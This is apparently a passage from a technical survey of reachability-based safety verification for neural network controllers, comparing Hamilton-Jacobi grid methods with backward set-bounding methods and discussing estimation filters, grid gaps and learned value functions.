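The taxiing analysis assumes that the image depends only on the current state. Many controllers also filter their measurements over time. The filter's memory then affects the next input, so it has to be part of the state.

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* considers systems in which the estimation filter is fixed but the control input can still be chosen. The state includes estimates of the unmeasured variables, instead of the variables themselves, and the covariance matrix that describes the uncertainty of those estimates. Three unmeasured variables are thus replaced by three estimates and six covariance entries. An adversary chooses the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, within a bound that depends on the covariance. In simulation, safety filters built this way nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when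 a safety filter treated the estimate as the true state.

The guarantee limits the probability of failure at each instant, but not over a whole trajectory. If the limit is 1% at each instant, the probability of at least one failure during a long run may be much higher. The paper also describes RoVer-CoRe, which is closer to the fixed-controller problem. It combines the controller, the observations and the filter into one closed loop that standard reachability tools can analyse.

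### Why a grid solution is not a proof about the network

Even with a perfect simulator, the taxiing map doesn't prove where the network is safe, because the solver queries the network only at grid points. These are 0.22 metres apart across the runway, 1.5 metres apart along it and 0.56° apart in heading, and the network's output could be quite different between them.

Rober and colleagues found a narrow fault of this kind in a network that steers a robot around a square obstacle. The network outputs the heading as an angle between 0 and 2π. To the right of the obstacle, the correct angle is just above 0 on one side of the centre line and just below 2π on the other. These are almost the same direction, but the network's output is continuous, so in a narrow strip around the centre line it passes through all the angles in between, including π, which points the robot straight back at the obstacle.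 If the nearest grid points lie on either side of this strip, the network outputs safe headings at all of them.

Fixing the policy also doesn't remove the grid solver's own error, which can still fall on either side.

The equation also assumes that the controller updates its input continuously. A controller that updates ten times a second, like the safety filter described earlier, can start braking up to 2 metres too late at 20 m/s. A car that should stop with one metre to spare may then crash, even though an exact solution of the equation classes its starting state as safe.

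Some networks instead score each possible action, and the controller picks the one with the best score. The chosen action can change abruptly where two scores are equal, so the system may no longer have a unique trajectory from each starting state. A conservative analysis can let an adversary choose among the actions that might have the best score in each cell.

The same approach can cover the states between grid points. Suppose an engineer can prove that a network intended to brake at 5 m/s² outputs between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s² throughout the relevant region. If the adversary can choose any value in this range, the worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 40 to 41.7 metres. The result covers every output the network can produce in that region, although the grid's numerical error remains.

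### Bounding the network over whole cells

Some verification methods compute sets from bounds on the network's output, without a value function. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) does this for discrete-time linear systems. It computes backprojection sets, which contain the states from which the network's policy leads to the target.

Running the network backwards would be difficult because many inputs can produce the same output. Their method avoids this with three calculations for each time step:

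1. Ignore the network and find a box that contains every state from which some admissible input leads to the target.
2. Use a tool called CROWN to bound the network's output over this box between two linear functions of the state.
3. Find the smallest box that contains every state from which some input between these bounds leads to the target.

The final box becomes the target for the preceding time step. Finding each box requires two linear programs per state variable, one for each end of its range.

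For example, suppose the state x moves to x + u in one step, u lies between −1 and 1, and the target is [−1, 1]. The first box is [−2, 2]. If the network's output is within 0.1 of x/2 throughout this box, a positive x moves to at least 1.5x − 0.1, so it can reach the target only if x is at most about 0.73. By symmetry, the final box is [−0.73, 0.73]. This box lies inside the target, so no state outside the target can enter the target, and the calculation can stop.

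Each approximation can only add states, so the boxes contain the whole true set. If neither the target nor any box overlaps the starting region, the network provably keeps the system out of the target at every time step considered. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* also computes the under-approximations needed when the target is a goal to reach.

The boxes can be much larger than necessary. Rober and colleagues tested several versions of the method on a double integrator with a small network. The final box had about 25 times the area of the tightest box around the true set with the basic version, and about four times with the most accurate one.

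Dividing the first box into smaller cells gives tighter bounds on the network but requires more linear programs. For a six-variable quadrotor whose controller had two hidden layers of 20 units, a uniform division needed 15,625 cells and about 23 minutes to certify safety. Dividing only the cells that contributed most to the error, with a limit of 750 cells, reduced the time to 28 seconds.

This example is simple for one with six variables. The quadrotor model is linear, and one backward step is enough because the first backward box already lies inside the target. The target includes only speeds of up to 1 in each direction, so the certificate doesn't rule out a quadrotor flying through the same space at a higher speed.

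For nonlinear systems, Rober and colleagues bound the dynamics with piecewise-linear functions and solve mixed-integer programs. They certified the robot with the heading fault over nine time steps. The backward sets extended to the right of the obstacle, which revealed the fault, but the certificate still held because the starting region was on the left.

Akinwande and colleagues compute both over-approximations and under-approximations for nonlinear systems with disturbances, and combine them with forward analysis. Their backward test for a goal requires a single time step at which the system is certain to be in the goal from every starting state. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The drifting boat described earlier is certain to reach the harbour, but it would fail the test because it is not certain to be there at any particular moment.

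The table compares the two approaches to a fixed policy.

| | Chakraborty and Bansal | Rober and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | The policy's output at each grid point | The network's weights, with the state as its input |
| Time | Continuous | Discrete steps |
| Nonlinear dynamics | Used directly on the grid | Piecewise-linear bounds |
| Guarantee about the network | None between grid points | The boxes contain every state that leads to the target at a checked step |
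| Examples | 3 and 5 variables, with camera images | 6 variables for linear dynamics, 2 for nonlinear |

Rober and colleagues state in both papers that existing Hamilton-Jacobi tools cannot analyse neural feedback loops. Later in 2022, Chakraborty and Bansal used one of those tools to map the failures of two such systems. The claim is still reasonable if "analyse" means certifying the network, because a grid solver doesn't bound the network's output between grid points.

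Akinwande and colleagues describe a different trade-off. Methods that propagate sets generally scale better than Hamilton-Jacobi grids, but are less suited to working backwards.

Bounding methods are also hard to apply to camera images. Chakraborty and Bansal point out that most arrays of pixels aren't valid images, so even defining the set of possible inputs is difficult. A generative model can replace the camera, but the results are then only as accurate as that model.

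A discrete-time certificate doesn't cover the motion between steps. In the linear version of the obstacle problem, the robot can move up to one unit in each direction per step, and the obstacle is two units wide. The robot could cut through a corner of the obstacle between two steps and be outside it at both.

### What a learned value function could add

A learned value function V could be most useful when a system is too large to solve on a grid and its fixed controller faces a worst-case disturbance. The gradient of V can be used to compute a disturbance to simulate. If the simulation ends in failure, this proves that the controller can fail from that initial state, even if the learned values are inaccurate.

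Without a disturbance, the main advantage of learning the value function over simulating the system is speed. At 33 images per second, a ten-second simulation of the taxiing aircraft needs about 330 images. Training on the residual needs only one image for each sampled state, and the trained network returns a value without a simulation.

The learned values are also easier to check without a disturbance, because a single rollout from a state shows whether that state is in the policy's tube. Lin and Bansal's sampling test can then bound the fraction of failing states among the states that the learned function labels safe. The rollouts should use the actual controller, new images and the real update rate. Otherwise, they could repeat the errors in the training data.

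With a worst-case disturbance, a proof requires a bound on the residual at every state. The residual now contains π(x), so the verifier has to account for the controller as well as the value network and its gradient. If the controller uses images, the verifier also needs a model of the camera. If the controller is small and takes the state as its input, the verifier could replace π(x) in each cell with a proven range of outputs and assume the worst output in that range. This would be more conservative, but the verifier would not need to represent both networks in the same calculation.
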